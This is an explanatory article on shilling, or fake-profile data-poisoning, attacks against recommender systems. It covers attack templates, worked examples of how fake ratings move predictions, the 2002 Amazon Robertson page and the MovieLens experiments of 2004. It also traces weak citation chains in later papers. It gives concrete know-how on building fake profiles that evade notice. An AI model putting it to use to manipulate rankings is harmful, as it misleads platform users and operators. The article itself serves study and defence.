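# Attacks on recommender systems: fake profiles, coordinated behaviour, change over time and the thin record of real cases

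## How recommender systems learn from behaviour, and what counts as an attack

A recommender system is software that uses data about users and items to select or rank items for a user, such as films on Netflix, products on Amazon, videos on YouTube or posts in a social media feed. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which bases recommendations on patterns in many users' behaviour rather than on the content of the items. The software can recommend a film because people with records similar to the viewer's liked it, without any information about its plot or cast. Anyone who can open an account can add to the behavioural data, and so may be able to change what other people see.

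Researchers have studied this possibility since the early 2000s. Their oldest name for it is the shilling attack, or profile injection, after the shill who poses as an ordinary customer to praise a seller's goods. *The Like Trap* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents that receive recommendations, still defines shilling much as the early work did, as an adversary injecting fake profiles or interactions to manipulate what a system recommends. Shilling is one form of data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from, whatever the model is for.

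### From a table of behaviour to a recommendation

The simplest way to store the data is in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A user's row is their profile. Most cells are empty because users have watched or bought only a small fraction of the items, and the recommender's task is to estimate the missing values.

Some cells hold explicit ratings, such as stars out of five. Others hold behaviour from which the software infers a preference, such as clicks, views, purchases or time spent on a page. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005), in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, pointed out that this behaviour doesn't show what people dislike. Visitors who spent less time on page A than on page B may have liked B more, but they didn't necessarily dislike A. To fake a browsing record, an attacker needs software that moves through the site as a visitor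 would. Honest users can also leave misleading data, for example through accidental clicks or presents bought to suit someone else's taste (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023, *Robust Recommender System*), so a strange-looking profile is weak evidence of an attack.

Nearest-neighbour systems work on the table directly. To estimate whether Alice will like a book, the software finds the rows most similar to hers and combines the ratings those users gave it. (A variant compares columns, looking for items with similar patterns of ratings.) Burke and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a toy bookshop of seven genuine users plus Alice, where ratings run from 0 to 1 and an author called Eve wants to sell Book 6. These are some of the rows:

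| Profile | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 | Book 6 | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | ? | |
| User 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| User 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Attack 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Attack 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.97 |

Without the fake profiles, Alice's closest match is User 3, who hated Eve's book, so the predicted rating is 0.0. Eve then adds five profiles, each copying an existing user's ratings but giving her own book a top rating. One of them matches Alice exactly, and the prediction rises to 1.0. Using the three closest matches instead of one doesn't help here, because two of the three are Eve's. The example assumes that Eve knows every rating in the shop, and Burke and colleagues doubt that a real attacker could copy the data so precisely.

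Matrix factorisation replaces the comparison of rows with a trained model. Training gives each user and each item a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, the model multiplies each number in the user's list by the matching number in the item's list and adds the results. If a user's list is (0.9, 0.2) and a film's is (4, 1), the prediction is 0.9 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. Nobody decides what the numbers stand for; training adjusts them until the predictions are as close as possible to the ratings in the table. Each item has only one list, which is used for every user, so false ratings that change the list can affect real users' predictions. Suppose another film starts at (1, 3), which gives the same user a prediction of 1.5. Fake profiles that give high ratings to both this film and films with a large first number might pull its list to (3, 3). The user's prediction would then rise to 3.3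 without her having done anything.

Engagement-ranked feeds, the third family, order posts or videos by how likely the user is to act on them. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the core of nearly every large platform's feed this way. At the time, Facebook ranked by a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. YouTube ranked by expected watch time, having dropped click-through rate in 2012 because it rewarded lurid thumbnails. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that the ranking formula Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted retweet and 54 times that of a predicted like. Those figures are now out of date, as Twitter, renamed X, ranks its "For You" feed with a transformer,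 the type of neural network behind language models (X, 2026). In such a system, fake engagement helps an attacker only if it raises the model's estimate of what other people will do.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

An attacker uses a push attack to get an item recommended more often and a nuke attack to get it recommended less often. In both cases, that item is called the target item. An attacker may instead seek general damage, making all the recommendations worse. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) associates targeted attacks with individual sellers and general damage with rivals of the platform. Real aims may not fit these categories neatly. Burke and colleagues observe that a seller who gets her book into a user's recommendations gains little if competing titles are there too. They propose scoring an attack by comparing,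 before and after it, the value to the attacker of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability.

What an attacker can do depends heavily on how much she knows. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard scale. A white-box attacker has the prediction method, its trained parameters and the full history of users' behaviour. A grey-box attacker has some of this. A black-box attacker has none of it, and usually has to approximate the recommender with a surrogate model built from whatever she can observe, then design the attack against that model. Experiments that give the attacker the whole dataset are therefore little guide to an outsider's chances. Even when the code is published, an outsider may still have to guess a good deal. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, found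 X's newer release less transparent than it looks, because earlier versions contained readable preferences, including one for Elon Musk's posts, whereas a trained model now controls the selection.

Attackers are also limited by how much effort they can put in. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, divide this effort into gathering knowledge and carrying out the attack. Software can generate ratings easily, but a site can limit how fast anyone builds up a profile, which favours attacks that need only a few short profiles. Most experiments express the attacker's limit as an attack size (the number of fake users) and a profile size (the number of ratings each one gives). Attackers also need to avoid detection, and a larger group of fake users is easier to spot.

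Attacks also differ in where the attacker interferes. Poisoning adds false data to the system's training data. Other attacks leave the model unchanged and alter its input when it makes a recommendation. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an online marketplace, where planting false purchase records could tilt the rankings for many shoppers over a long period, while tampering with one shopper's browsing history would affect that shopper's current session. They call tampering with real users' histories "profile pollution" and think it is hard to do on a large scale, because it usually relies on a security flaw that lets an outsider act through the victim's browser.

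The two overlap more than their definitions suggest. A nearest-neighbour system has no separate model to train, so a false row can take effect the next time the software compares rows. Attackers can also change an item's description without inventing any users. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a growing weakness, since recommenders built on language models rely more on item text. Wang and colleagues warn that the effect of poisoning may weaken as a live service gathers new data and updates its model, which tests on a fixed dataset cannot measure.

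### Fake accounts, borrowed accounts and real crowds

So far, Eve has used accounts she made up. She could also hijack other people's accounts, or pay the owners to rate as she asks. Or she could persuade real users to act together, without controlling their accounts or paying them.

Researchers do not agree on how many of these are attacks. Mobasher and colleagues define attack profiles as biased data tied to fictitious identities, which excludes paid reviewers who use real accounts. But Nguyen and colleagues give people who post fraudulent ratings for a small fee as a prime example of poisoning. Customers who give a product one star in sincere protest do not clearly fit either description.

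The dispute over what counts as an attack is partly about what a recommender is for. Burke and colleagues note that in most information systems, an unknown user's ability to change how the system behaves would amount to an attack, but a recommender exists to let the public do that. Influence is therefore illegitimate only when it involves something else, such as a false identity, an undisclosed payment or astroturfing, which is coordinated activity made to look like spontaneous popular support. The recommender's data may not show any of these. A fake account, a hired reviewer and a sincere enthusiast can produce identical records, which will affect the same algorithm in the same way. In any particular case, it is more useful to find out who controlled the accounts and whether the behaviour was sincere than to settle whether the word "attack" applies.

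### Two ways to measure an effect

Prediction shift is the average change, across users, in the predicted rating of the attacked item. Suppose four users have predicted ratings for a film of 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 before an attack, and 3.0, 3.5, 3.5 and 4.0 after it. The changes are 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the prediction shift is 0.75. Researchers who test several target items then average the shifts across those items.

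Hit ratio is the share of users whose list of top recommendations contains the target item. The length of the list is usually written N. A film in the top ten for 30 out of 200 users has a hit ratio of 0.15 at N = 10.

An attack can raise a film's predicted ratings without changing its hit ratio. If each of the four users above already has ten films with predictions over 4.2, the attacked film enters nobody's top ten, and its hit ratio stays at zero despite the prediction shift of 0.75. A film that started at 4.1 for all four might need a shift of little more than 0.1 to enter every list. For this reason, *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) treats prediction shift as a sign that an attack moved predictions in the intended direction, not as a measure of its power. The paper also uses a third measure, which divides the change in predicted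 rating by the distance between the original prediction and the maximum rating. On a five-point scale, a rise from 4.0 to 4.5 covers half the available distance, while a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 covers a sixth.

Hit ratio is the better guide to what users might notice, but it only measures whether an item appears in their recommendation lists, not whether they buy it.

### Three questions about any case

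Reports of attacks often provide evidence that someone attempted manipulation, but not that recommendations changed because of it or that people saw, bought or believed anything different. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

An attempt to manipulate a recommender system leaves traces such as batches of accounts, payment records or advertisements for the service. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 *New York Times* report on the sale of fake YouTube views as part of the motivation for their survey. The sale of fake views is good evidence that people try to manipulate YouTube, but it doesn't show that YouTube recommended any of the videos more often, since a platform may discount false views or remove them before they affect a ranking.

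To answer the second question, an investigator has to know what the system would have recommended without the attack. In a simulation, the investigator can easily find out by training the model once with the fake profiles and once without, then comparing the results. However, this comparison uses a frozen dataset, with no real attacker and no users to mislead. Outsiders can't run a second copy of a live service, and ordinary popularity varies so erratically that it can hide an effect or look like one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay cites a 2016 study in which the best model explained no more than half the variation in retweets, and a 2022 paper in which a TikTok account's most popular video had, on average, 64 times the views of its median one. A video that takes off after a burst of fake likes might have taken off without them. A small manipulation can also have a large effect.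 In the essay's simulation of a post spreading through a network, cutting each user's chance of seeing it by 10% made almost no difference, while a cut of 20% reduced its reach tenfold.

The third question is whether the manipulation changed what people bought or believed. A changed list is not enough to show this, because Alice may scroll past Eve's book. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. To show a change, a study has to observe purchases or beliefs and compare them with those of similar people whom the manipulation did not reach.

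A false review may also persuade people who read it, even if the recommendations do not change. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2018 BBC report that false comments on review sites could affect £23 billion of spending by British customers. That estimate of the money at stake does not show how many purchases changed, or how much of any effect came through a recommender.

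## Amazon in 2002 and the company examples that papers cite

On Friday 6 December 2002, Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the American televangelist Pat Robertson, recommended a guide to anal sex for men. The guide appeared under the heading "Customers who shopped for this item also shopped for these items", along with another of Robertson's books. Amazon removed the link the same day, after someone pointed it out.

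The episode is unusual because Amazon commented publicly on a strange recommendation. It is also probably one of the incidents behind the claim, which researchers still repeat, that Amazon, Sony and eBay have all reported suffering shilling attacks. The evidence for that claim is much weaker than the number of papers making it suggests.

### The Robertson page

Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, a repost of a report by the technology news site CNET, attributed the list to software that tracked what Amazon's visitors looked at and bought. Viewing an item was apparently enough to count, since the heading referred to shopping and Amazon's spokeswoman spoke of customers "going to the same items". Researchers call this kind of signal co-visitation. When a user views two items in one session, the software treats that as a sign that the items are related.

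A basic version of such a list needs only a count of how many shoppers viewed each pair of items. Suppose 60 people visit the page for a minor book. Six of them also look at the author's previous book, and no other title attracts more than two. If five more people open both the minor book and an unrelated one, the unrelated book moves to second place, even if they buy nothing and write no reviews. Amazon may have used a more careful formula, but the example shows why a handful of people could change the list on a page with few visitors.

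Amazon spokeswoman Patty Smith called the pairing "a rather curious juxtaposition of the two titles". She said Amazon had investigated and found that it did not come from hundreds of customers visiting the same items as they shopped. She did not say how many shoppers had produced the pairing, or whether they had meant to. Her description would fit a few pranksters, a few shoppers with a real interest in both books, or people who opened both pages out of curiosity after a friend sent them the link.

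Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out*, a news round-up from the following week, was less cautious. It blamed "hackers" and, after quoting Smith, concluded that "someone tampered with Amazon's recommendations". This was the magazine's inference, because the words it quoted from Smith don't mention tampering. MetaFilter's *Amazon doctors recommendations* (2002) is a discussion thread that began the day after Amazon removed the link. One commenter there wondered whether people had bought the two books together to plant the recommendation.

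Other parts of the page offer better evidence of mischief. Amazon also let customers recommend products directly, and according to the CNET report, a section of these suggestions still linked to the sex manual late on Friday, after the automated link had gone. The following week, Christianity Today reported that people were targeting the page's "So you'd like to…" guides, which customers wrote themselves. Customers don't write suggestions by accident while browsing, so these links were deliberate. They make it more likely that a prank was behind the automated link too, but they don't prove it, because the people who wrote them may have seen that link and wanted to continue the joke.

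Writing a guide took no technical skill, and companies did it for commercial reasons. *Amazon list shilling* (Dash, October 2002) described an employee of Viking who had made over a thousand guides and almost as many "Listmania" lists. As a result, Viking's products appeared in almost any memory-related search on Amazon. Dash thought this must be helping sales and found it faintly like astroturfing, but considered it neither deceptive nor against Amazon's rules. The employee used his own name and a feature that Amazon had built for the purpose.

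Amazon was also adding odd entries that week. A message on the Robertson page said that customers who wear clothes also shop for clean underwear and cheetah-print slippers. Some MetaFilter users took similar messages on other pages as proof that Amazon faked its recommendations. A commenter who said he was closely involved with the feature at Amazon explained that it was a joke, but the complaints continued into the next day. A visitor to the Robertson page could see an automated list, suggestions from customers and a joke by the retailer, all in much the same wording, so a strange recommendation on such a page is weak evidence that anyone has attacked an algorithm.

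Unlike in most reports of manipulation, we know that the strange recommendation appeared on the Robertson page but can only infer, though reasonably, that someone tried to make it appear. We don't know whether the link affected anyone's purchases. Robertson had not commented when Christianity Today wrote about it.

### The examples in Lam and Riedl's paper

The introduction to *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) uses the examples of Amazon, Sony and eBay to show that people have reasons to deceive recommender systems and sometimes do. Lam and Riedl worked at GroupLens, the University of Minnesota research group that runs the film recommender MovieLens. The paper's experiments use film ratings and do not depend on the company examples.

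The Sony example dates from June 2001, when Sony Pictures admitted that it had promoted several new films with quotes from critics who did not exist. Sony was the deceiver rather than the victim, and the deception was in its advertising. It involved no user accounts, ratings or recommendation software. Lam and Riedl put the word "recommendations" in quotation marks when they described it.

On eBay, members bought good feedback from other members to improve their own reputations. *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007) later reported that John Morgan and Jennifer Brown, of the University of California, Berkeley, had found an active market in feedback on the site. According to Morgan, people bought better reputations so they could charge higher prices later, presumably in larger transactions. Post, Shah and Mislove, who designed an alternative reputation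 system called Bazaar, write that accounts on online marketplaces are often free, so users can collude or open extra accounts to manipulate reputations, and the people they defraud lose money.

This is good evidence that people manipulated sellers' reputations. A feedback score helps a buyer judge whether a seller is likely to be honest, but it doesn't determine which camera or book the buyer sees. If a marketplace also used sellers' scores to rank its listings, bought feedback could change the ranking, though that would need separate evidence.

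The remaining example is Amazon, which according to Lam and Riedl had found its recommenders open to some abuse on "at least two different occasions". They don't describe either occasion, and their footnotes give only two bare web links, one to Wired and one to CNET. The CNET link is probably to the Robertson story. The paper doesn't explain what happened in the other case, or even whether it involved an algorithm.

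That last doubt arises because the paper's introduction uses "recommender" in a broad sense. It counts customers' reviews and lists on Amazon as "manually operated" recommenders, and eBay's feedback scores as a recommender system. In that sense, bought feedback on eBay is abuse of a recommender, and a misleading Listmania list would be too. The paper then narrows its subject to automated collaborative filtering, which its experiments test. A reader who forgets this change of subject could easily conclude that someone had attacked the collaborative filtering of all three companies.

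### How later papers changed the claim

In *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote that Sony, Amazon and eBay had "reported that they suffered from Shilling Attacks in practice". They cited only Lam and Riedl for this claim. Their next sentence defined a shilling attack as the injection of fake user profiles to deceive a recommender system.

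By that definition, the claim is wrong about Sony, which had admitted to deceiving the public and had not reported being deceived. The 2004 paper also doesn't support the claim about eBay, where the problem was bought feedback on members' reputations. The claim is closest to true for Amazon, because the Robertson list was automated and the company investigated it, but Smith's statement mentioned neither fake profiles nor an attack. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) repeats the claim about all three companies and also cites only the 2004 paper for it.

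Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the claim in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* without citing the paper it came from. They wrote that large companies such as Amazon, Sony and eBay "have also reported that they have suffered from such attacks in practice". One of their two sources is Lin and colleagues, whose citations lead back to Lam and Riedl and from there to the news stories.

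Their other source is *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020). Its introduction argues that outsiders have both the means and a motive to attack. Anyone can collect public ratings and reviews from Amazon, and Twitter and Quora also expose much of the behaviour that their recommendations depend on. For the motive, the paper cites a *Forbes* article for the figure that each extra star in a product's rating can raise the seller's revenue by 5 to 9 percent. This is a good reason to expect that people will try to manipulate ratings, but the introduction doesn't describe any attacks on Amazon, Sony or eBay, so it isn't evidence that those companies reported one.

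In their 2024 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe companies that pay people to post fraudulent ratings, and then state that marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay "suffer from such attacks daily". The first of their three sources is Lam and Riedl, who mention "at least two different occasions" at Amazon, which cannot support a claim about daily attacks. Lam and Riedl also describe eBay as continually dealing with members who subvert its feedback system. This is closer to the claim, but it concerns reputations rather than recommendations.

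The survey also cites *A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (Li, Kim and Sy, 2021), which is about Amazon's voice assistant. Li and colleagues identify six places where an attacker could interfere with Alexa, from the microphone to the cloud storage behind its voice apps. In one attack, a device plays commands at frequencies that people cannot hear. In another, a malicious app has a name that sounds like a legitimate app's, so Alexa opens the wrong one. None of the six places involves product ratings or recommendations on Amazon's marketplace, so the paper does not support the statement that the marketplace suffers fraudulent ratings every day.

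The remaining source is *Attacks on eBay* (2016), by Sidhu, Sakhuja and Zhou, which the survey lists without a journal, conference or publisher. Judging by its title, it may well support what the survey says about eBay. To support the whole sentence, it would also have to cover Amazon and address frequency.

Nguyen and colleagues also change the Sony story. In 2004, Lam and Riedl cited a BBC report as evidence that the film company had invented critics and quotes for its publicity. Twenty years later, Nguyen and colleagues cite the same report for the use of fake reviews to get particular films recommended more often. They call this a "well-documented example" of a poisoning attack, which is an attack on the data a recommender learns from.

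These mistakes do not affect the papers' experiments, because the company examples are there only to show that the problem is worth studying. The mistakes do matter for judging how often real attacks happen. Four papers published between 2022 and 2025 take much of their support for attacks on well-known companies from one paragraph written in 2004, so they are not fully independent evidence. The claim about daily attacks could still be true of paid reviews, which are cheap to post and hard to count. Supporting it would require studies of the trade in reviews that also measure how those reviews affected Amazon's recommendations.

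## The MovieLens experiments of 2004: fake rating profiles

Apart from one paragraph of company examples, Lam and Riedl's paper describes 24 simulated attacks on ratings from MovieLens. O'Mahony and colleagues had already shown that fake profiles could raise or lower predicted ratings in a system that compares users. Lam and Riedl wanted to know whether a different method would be harder to manipulate, whether the attacked films would reach people's recommendation lists, and whether a site's operators would notice the attacks.

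They tested two nearest-neighbour methods, both of which MovieLens had used. The user-user method compares people and the item-item method compares films.

### How the software counts a fake vote

The user-user method predicts user u's rating of film i with this formula:

p(u, i) = r̄(u) + ( Σ w(u, v) × [r(v, i) − r̄(v)] ) ÷ ( Σ |w(u, v)| )

The prediction starts from r̄(u), the average of all u's ratings. The software then adjusts it using u's neighbours, the 20 people most similar to u among those who have rated the film. Each neighbour v contributes r(v, i) − r̄(v), the gap between v's rating of the film and v's average, which corrects for people who rate everything generously. The weight w(u, v) is the similarity between u and v, so neighbours with tastes closer to u's affect the prediction more.

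Similarity here is the correlation between two people's ratings of the films both have rated. It is 1 if their ratings rise and fall together, and 0 if there is no pattern. Lam and Riedl's version ignored anyone with a similarity below 0.1.

Suppose Alice, Ben and Chloe are real users, and Eve has added one fake profile to promote Film T:

| Profile | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film T | Average | Similarity to Alice |
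|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? | 3.0 | |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Chloe | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Fake | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.4 | 0.95 |

Without the fake profile, Ben's vote on Film T is 1 − 2.6 = −1.6 and Chloe's is 0, so Alice's predicted rating is 3 + (0.80 × −1.6 + 0.60 × 0) ÷ 1.40, or 2.09. The fake profile's vote is 5 − 3.4 = +1.6, with a weight of 0.95. Adding it raises the prediction by about one point, to 3 + (−1.28 + 0 + 1.52) ÷ 2.35, or 3.10. The fake profile carries more weight than either real user because its ratings are more similar to Alice's.

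Eve didn't need to see Alice's ratings to do this. Films A to D are the filler items, which the fake profile rates to look ordinary, and Eve rated each one close to its average. People agree to some extent about which films are good, so a profile of average ratings resembles many users' profiles. Random filler is less useful. A fake profile that rated the four films 2, 4, 4 and 2 would have a similarity of 0 to Alice's, so its five stars for Film T would have no effect on the rating predicted for her.

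The software that Lam and Riedl tested also reduced the similarity between two users if they had rated fewer than 50 films in common, in proportion to the number they shared. Eve's fake profile shares only four films with Alice, so its similarity to her would fall to 4/50 of 0.95, or 0.076. Lam and Riedl avoided this reduction by having every fake user rate every film in the dataset.

The item-item formula leaves a fake user much less room:

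p(u, i) = ( Σ s(i, j) × r(u, j) ) ÷ ( Σ |s(i, j)| )

Here j stands for the films rated by u that are most similar to film i, up to a limit of 20. The similarity s(i, j) is high if people who rate one film above their own average tend to do the same for the other. The prediction is a weighted average of Alice's own ratings. If Film T's closest matches are Film C, with a similarity of 0.6, and Film D, with 0.3, her predicted rating is (0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1) ÷ 0.9, or 1.67.

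That sum doesn't include other people's ratings of Film T, so Eve can change the prediction only by changing how similar Film T is to other films. If she could raise its similarity to Film A, which Alice loves, to 0.9, the prediction would become (0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1) ÷ 1.8, or 3.33.

### The 24 attacks

In the dataset, 7,463 users had given 3,404 films a total of 999,799 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Lam and Riedl chose 22 target films, ranging from a future release with no ratings to a film with 2,654. Every fake user gave all 22 films a 5 in a push attack and a 1 in a nuke attack.

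The fake users rated the other films in one of two ways. In random-type profiles, the ratings came from a bell curve centred on 3.6, the average of all ratings in the dataset. In average-type profiles, each rating came from a bell curve centred on that film's own average. This required more knowledge, but MovieLens and the Internet Movie Database both displayed the averages. Lam and Riedl ran every combination of the two methods, the two kinds of profile and the two aims, with 25, 50 and 100 fake users.

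To measure the effect on recommendations, they calculated how many of the 22 target films a user could expect to find in the top 40, assuming the software ordered tied films at random. This differs from hit ratio, which tracks one item at a time. They chose 40 because half of the 137,991 recommendation searches in MovieLens's logs ended within the first 40 films.

These are the results with 100 fake users:

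| Aim | Filler ratings | Method | Change in predicted rating | Change in top-40 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Random | User-user | +0.83 | +1,649% |
| Push | Average | User-user | +1.30 | +1,918% |
| Push | Random | Item-item | +0.07 | +229% |
| Push | Average | Item-item | +0.47 | +117% |
| Nuke | Random | User-user | −0.76 | −32% |
| Nuke | Average | User-user | −0.96 | −75% |
| Nuke | Random | Item-item | +0.09 | +333% |
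| Nuke | Average | Item-item | −0.36 | −71% |

Before the attack, the user-user method put an average of 0.57 target films in each user's top 40. The attack raised this by 1,918% to about 11.5, more than a quarter of the list. The same attack raised the item-item method's average from 0.24 to only about 0.5, which an attacker would probably find disappointing.

The item-item rows also show that predicted ratings can be a poor guide to recommendations. Average-type profiles moved predictions almost seven times as far as random ones, yet they added fewer appearances in the top 40. Increasing the number of average-type fakes from 25 to 100 reduced the gain in appearances from 158% to 117%. Random-type profiles made the target films appear more often even when they gave those films the lowest possible rating. Lam and Riedl did not know why, though in small examples they had seen attacks that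 lowered an item for one user and raised it for others.

Average-type nuke attacks, by contrast, cut appearances by roughly the same proportion under both methods. In these tests, the item-item method was mostly better at resisting promotion.

A colleague of Lam and Riedl suspected that the user-user method did badly only because it consulted 20 neighbours, few enough for fake profiles to displace the real ones. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the tests with 500 neighbours. The results hardly changed, and the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack.

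A film's existing number of ratings made much more difference. Under the user-user method, films with few ratings were the easiest to push into the top 40, and popularity accounted for most of the variation between films (r² = 0.874). The likely reason is that the formula only allows people who have rated a film to be neighbours for it, so a film with seven genuine ratings leaves at least 13 of the 20 places open to fake profiles. For a film with 2,654 ratings, the fakes have to compete with many more real people. New releases, which a studio would most want to promote, are therefore the easiest films to attack.

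### Would anyone have noticed?

Operators commonly judge a recommender by its mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, measured on ratings held back for testing. None of the 24 attacks raised this error by more than 0.023. The push attack that filled a quarter of users' lists raised it by 0.019.

A small rise is to be expected, because the measure averages the error over all ratings. By the paper's counts, the 22 target films together had 10,010 genuine ratings, about 1% of the dataset. An extra error of a full point on every one of those ratings would add only about 0.01 to the overall figure. An operator who watched only this figure could easily miss the attack.

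Lam and Riedl set out to show that such measures cannot detect an attack, but concluded that their evidence was insufficient either way. Some of the increases were as large as the differences researchers call significant when comparing two algorithms, and a sharp jump of that size on a live site might make an engineer look further. The fake users would also have been obvious to anyone who checked how many films each account had rated.

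Lam and Riedl undertook the study partly because a long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people often shilled new films on the site. They searched hard for rating behaviour that fitted this suspicion and found none. The search can't rule out a subtle attack, since they thought better detection tools were still needed, but it is a rare case of researchers checking the records of a working service and reporting a negative result.

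### How realistic the attack was

The attack's 100 fake users equalled only 1.3% of the number of real users, but they added about 340,000 ratings, a third as many as all the real users had given. Each fake user rated all 3,404 films, while the average real user had rated 134. Even a crude limit on how quickly an account can submit ratings would have made the attack slow to carry out.

Smaller attacks did nearly as well. Twenty-five average-type profiles, which added about 85,000 ratings, raised user-user predictions by 1.03 points, compared with 1.30 for a hundred. Later work suggests that the profiles could have been much shorter. Mobasher and colleagues at DePaul University in Chicago reported that average-type profiles worked just as well against a user-user system when they rated only a small subset of items. In a small test reported in *Understanding Shilling Attacks and Their Detection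 Traits*, Sundar, Li and colleagues (2020) found that longer profiles could even weaken an attack, because rating more items can make a fake profile less like those of real users.

These results don't quite settle whether short profiles work. The DePaul group doesn't mention any penalty for having few films in common when it describes its user-user method, and that penalty was why Lam and Riedl made their profiles so long. A short profile may work well on one version of the algorithm and fail on another, and an outsider usually can't tell which version a site is running.

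An attacker also needs information about the ratings. Lam and Riedl assumed that the attacker could look up every film's average rating but could not see individual users' ratings. In *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Aiolli, Conti and colleagues assumed an attacker who began with no information and had to collect public ratings with a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically. They built fake profiles from the ratings it gathered and tested them on a nearest-neighbour recommender, the type that had looked so weak in 2004.

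The crawler could reconstruct up to 65% of the neighbourhoods in a medium-sized dataset and up to 90% in a small one, but this was usually not enough for the standard attacks to succeed. Some of them might work on small datasets, with limitations. Aiolli and colleagues also chose the number of fake users to match what a real attacker could manage. Their result suggests that much of the danger in earlier experiments came from generous assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and resources, at least for sites with a large catalogue and many users.

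The other big simplification is that the data were frozen, whereas real users of the live site would have gone on rating films. If an attacked film was new, their honest ratings might soon have outnumbered the fake ones. The effect would then probably have shrunk, because popular films tended to be less vulnerable.

It might also have grown. In an earlier experiment by Cosley and colleagues, including Lam and Riedl, people who saw altered predictions tended to rate films closer to those predictions. It is unclear whether they had changed their minds, but either way their new ratings would enter the dataset as genuine opinions and could influence other people's predictions, even after the operators had deleted the fakes.

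### The templates that followed

After 2004 the DePaul group, which included Burke and Mobasher, looked for attacks that needed less knowledge or effort. They started from the work of O'Mahony and colleagues, whose fake profiles copied real users' ratings exactly, except for the rating of the target. Burke and colleagues called this a perfect knowledge attack, and their bookshop example was one.

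Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, set out the resulting templates in a common form. Every fake profile contains the target item, some filler items and a large number of items that it leaves unrated. Some templates add a few selected items, which the attacker chooses deliberately to make the profile resemble certain users. On a five-point scale, the templates look like this:

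| Template | Selected items | Filler items | Target item | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Ratings around the site's overall average | 5 or 1 | The overall average |
| Average | None | Ratings around each item's own average | 5 or 1 | The average for every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Very popular items, all rated 5 | Ratings around the site's overall average | 5 | Which items are popular, and the overall average |
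| Segment | Items that a chosen audience likes, all rated 5 | All rated 1 | 5 | A few of that audience's favourites |
| Love/hate | None | All rated 5 | 1 | Nothing about the ratings |

The bandwagon attack exploits the large share of ratings that go to a few best-sellers. If an attacker's fake profiles all include *The Da Vinci Code*, they will overlap with the profiles of many real readers, and the attacker can find out what is selling well from any newspaper. O'Mahony and colleagues had tried a version with two well-liked items. Burke and colleagues thought a practical attack would need more, because working systems require a minimum overlap between users. In the DePaul tests, the bandwagon attack did almost as well as the average attack against user-user systems, without requiring knowledge of each item's average rating.

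Williams found the love/hate attack, despite its simplicity, to be one of the most effective ways to nuke an item in a user-user system. The prediction formula suggests why, because it counts a neighbour's vote as their rating of the target minus their average rating. A fake that gives 30 films a 5 and the target a 1 has an average rating of about 4.9, so its vote is −3.9. An average-type fake that also gives the target a 1 but has an average rating of 3.6 casts a vote of only −2.6. A love/hate profile therefore pulls the prediction down harder when it is among a user's neighbours.

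Sundar and colleagues list several later variations. In a reverse bandwagon attack, the fake profiles give low ratings to the target and to items that are already widely disliked. In a probe attack, which works only on sites that show users their predicted ratings, the attacker rates a few items honestly, then uses the site's suggestions to build a profile that resembles those of real users. Sundar and colleagues consider the less demanding attacks the greater practical threat, despite their weaker effects, because the more powerful ones would probably need help from a company insider.

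### Why segment attacks changed the advice on item-item methods

Lam and Riedl had advised operators to prefer item-item methods, partly because these seemed harder to attack. The DePaul group found the same in its early tests, where random, average and bandwagon profiles all had much less effect on an item-item system than on a user-user one.

Burke and colleagues explained that the two methods call for different kinds of fake profile. Eve needs profiles that look like people to attack a user-user system, but to attack an item-item system she has to make her book's ratings resemble those of books her readers already like and differ from those of other books. Ordinary fake profiles don't create much of that contrast.

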